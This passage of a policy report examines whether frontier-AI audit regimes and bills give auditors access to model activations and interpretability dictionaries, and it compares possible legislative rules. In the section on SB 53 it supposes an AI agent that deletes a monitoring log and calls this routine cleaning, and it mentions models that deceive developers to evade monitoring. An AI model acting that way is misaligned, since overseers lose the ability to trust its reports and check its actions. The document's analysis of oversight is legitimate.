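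According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), independent evaluators should get adequate access under the code, for example to "model activations, gradients, logits, chains-of-thought" and the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions. Gradients measure how a small change inside the model would affect its output, and logits are the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The list doesn't include trained dictionaries or the company's other interpretability tools.

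A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The first exemption could matter for compressed models. Duan found that many features differ between an original model and its compressed version, but the two might still look comparably safe in ordinary tests.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

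The United States has relied mainly on voluntary promises. In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding".

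The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a list of deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic must each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

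None of these commitments specifies what the auditor may see or which methods it should use. Stan points out that they also set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to review its paperwork. The January standards could include checks on a model's activations, but each company sets its own standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still fair for this kind of audit, because a firm that is good at checking cybersecurity procedures may have nobody who can tell a reliable feature from a badly labelled one.

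### What the government testing institutes receive

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give it major new models before and after public release. In September 2025 Anthropic reported giving both organizations versions of its systems with and without safeguards, details of how the safeguards worked, and direct access to its classifiers' scores.

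This access goes well beyond what the public service offers. Classifier scores, like feature strengths, are numbers that the company's tools calculate and users never see. But no public account of the agreements appears to include a commitment to share activations, interpretability tools or dictionaries. The institutes may receive more in private, and if so, outsiders can't tell how much the institutes' conclusions depend on it.

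The White House added a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, under an executive order that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each called an important step (Fortune, 2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and that the government promises to protect their intellectual property. Testers could train a one-layer dictionary in 30 days if they received activations.

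DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft bill that would make CAISI permanent by establishing it in law. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations.

### Three federal bills and California's SB 53

Congress is considering three main bills on advanced AI, none of which has become law. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

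| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | A model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

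Hashim and colleagues explain who would do the testing under each bill but don't describe any right to activations or dictionaries. The SAFE draft looks the most promising for a dictionary audit because its evaluators would work inside the company and test models before the company uses them, even internally. But OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show that working inside a company doesn't guarantee access to activations. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

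Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called in September for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies". Schiff's MONITOR Act instead relies on outside organisations to verify safety, so its effectiveness would depend largely on what those organisations could demand to see.

The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. One of its definitions refers to a developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation, which an assessor could review largely from documents. The Foundation for American Innovation reported that the July bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits. The revised bill leaves stronger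 state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a state could require deeper access than Congress does.

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't entitle an auditor to weights, activations or dictionaries. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained, while SB 53 was still a bill, that these frameworks would cover a company's methods for assessing and reducing risks. The law lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing such frameworks, so the most widely accepted rule reveals little about any particular model's internals.

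SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident could create a use for a feature dictionary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws' definition, unlike the June federal draft's, covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. If an agent deleted a monitoring log and described this as routine cleaning, features related to concealment could help investigators decide whether the deletion was an accident. However, California doesn't require companies to examine those features or show them to anyone.

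### Three rules a legislature could adopt

A legislature that wanted to go further could require companies to publish their dictionaries, give them to a regulator in confidence, or let auditors study a model's internals with any tool they choose. These rules differ in how they affect trade secrets and in how well they would still work if researchers changed their methods for studying models.

| | Publish dictionaries | Supply them in confidence | White-box access with any tool |
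|---|---|---|---|
| Who could examine the internals? | Anyone, but for a closed model only through the dictionary | The regulator and its experts | The regulator and approved auditors |
| Does the auditor get activations? | Only if the weights are public | Only if the rule also requires them | Yes |
| What happens to trade secrets? | Anything the dictionary reveals stops being secret | They survive if the regulator prevents leaks | They survive if auditors prevent leaks, but more is at stake |
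| What if researchers stop using dictionaries? | Legislators must amend the rule | Legislators must amend the rule, unless it covers other tools | The rule still works |

#### Publication

Information generally counts as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. A company could claim trade secret protection for the design details in a closed model's dictionary. Publishing them would permanently end their secrecy, even if a court later ruled for the company.

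In the United States, the company could also claim compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government could owe compensation for disclosing data that a pesticide maker had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted when the law gave no such promise. A rule that applied only to future models, with clear notice, would therefore be safer than one that covered dictionaries companies had already trained. But notice may not be enough, because in 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies give the state ingredient lists that it could publish.

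These objections largely don't apply to open-weight models, whose design details are already public. A duty to publish feature dictionaries only for open-weight models would be easier to defend, and outsiders could make full use of the dictionaries. It might also discourage companies from publishing weights, so the cost of complying would have to stay low. Extending the duty to closed models would create more legal trouble, and the dictionaries would be less useful to auditors.

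Legislators would also have to decide what counts as a dictionary. If a law required "a sparse autoencoder for each model", a company could comply by training a tiny one on a single uninformative layer. A quality threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure quality. The law could also become outdated quickly, because leading teams have moved some of their effort to other methods.

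#### Confidential supply

A duty to give dictionaries to a regulator fits trade-secret law better than a duty to publish them. The EU's regulation already has suitable protections, including security requirements for experts and a procedure for identifying business secrets. A company would still worry about leaks, but a stolen dictionary would be much less useful to a rival than stolen weights.

The rule would also have to cover live activations, or at least activations recorded on texts the regulator chose, because the regulator couldn't use the dictionary without them.

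If the duty covered only existing dictionaries, it could also encourage companies to avoid it by not training any, or by deleting them after internal use. It would be better to tie the duty to companies' own safety claims. A company that cited a feature as evidence that a model is safe would have to give the regulator the dictionary, the training details and the transcripts behind the claim. The same wording could cover natural language autoencoders, probes and later tools without naming them. Companies might then cite less internal evidence, but they could no longer ask the public to rely on evidence that no outsider had checked.

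#### White-box access

The third rule would require the company to let an auditor read and change activations at any layer, and train tools on them. The auditor could use the company's dictionary, build another or study the neurons directly, so the law wouldn't prescribe one technique. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance group Fathom, warned in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He was arguing for a competitive market of independent verifiers, but his point applies equally to auditing methods.

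White-box access exposes more valuable secrets to an auditor than a dictionary does. A remote interface would reduce that risk, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, examine the threats to such evaluations and the safeguards that could protect both sides. The law would need to forbid both theft and unnecessary limits on access. Otherwise, a company could approve an auditor's tool and then return too few activations for it to work.

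The EU's implementing regulation is already close to this rule, but the Commission decides what access to require in each case, and auditors have no standing right to it. Legislators elsewhere could copy its general wording and explicitly add activations, to settle the argument over whether "system state" includes them.

A regulator can do little with a right to inspect unless it has the staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that proposed mandatory assessments would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. It suggests that with only about five leading companies to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. They could also reuse their own tools across audits instead of learning each company's dictionary from scratch.
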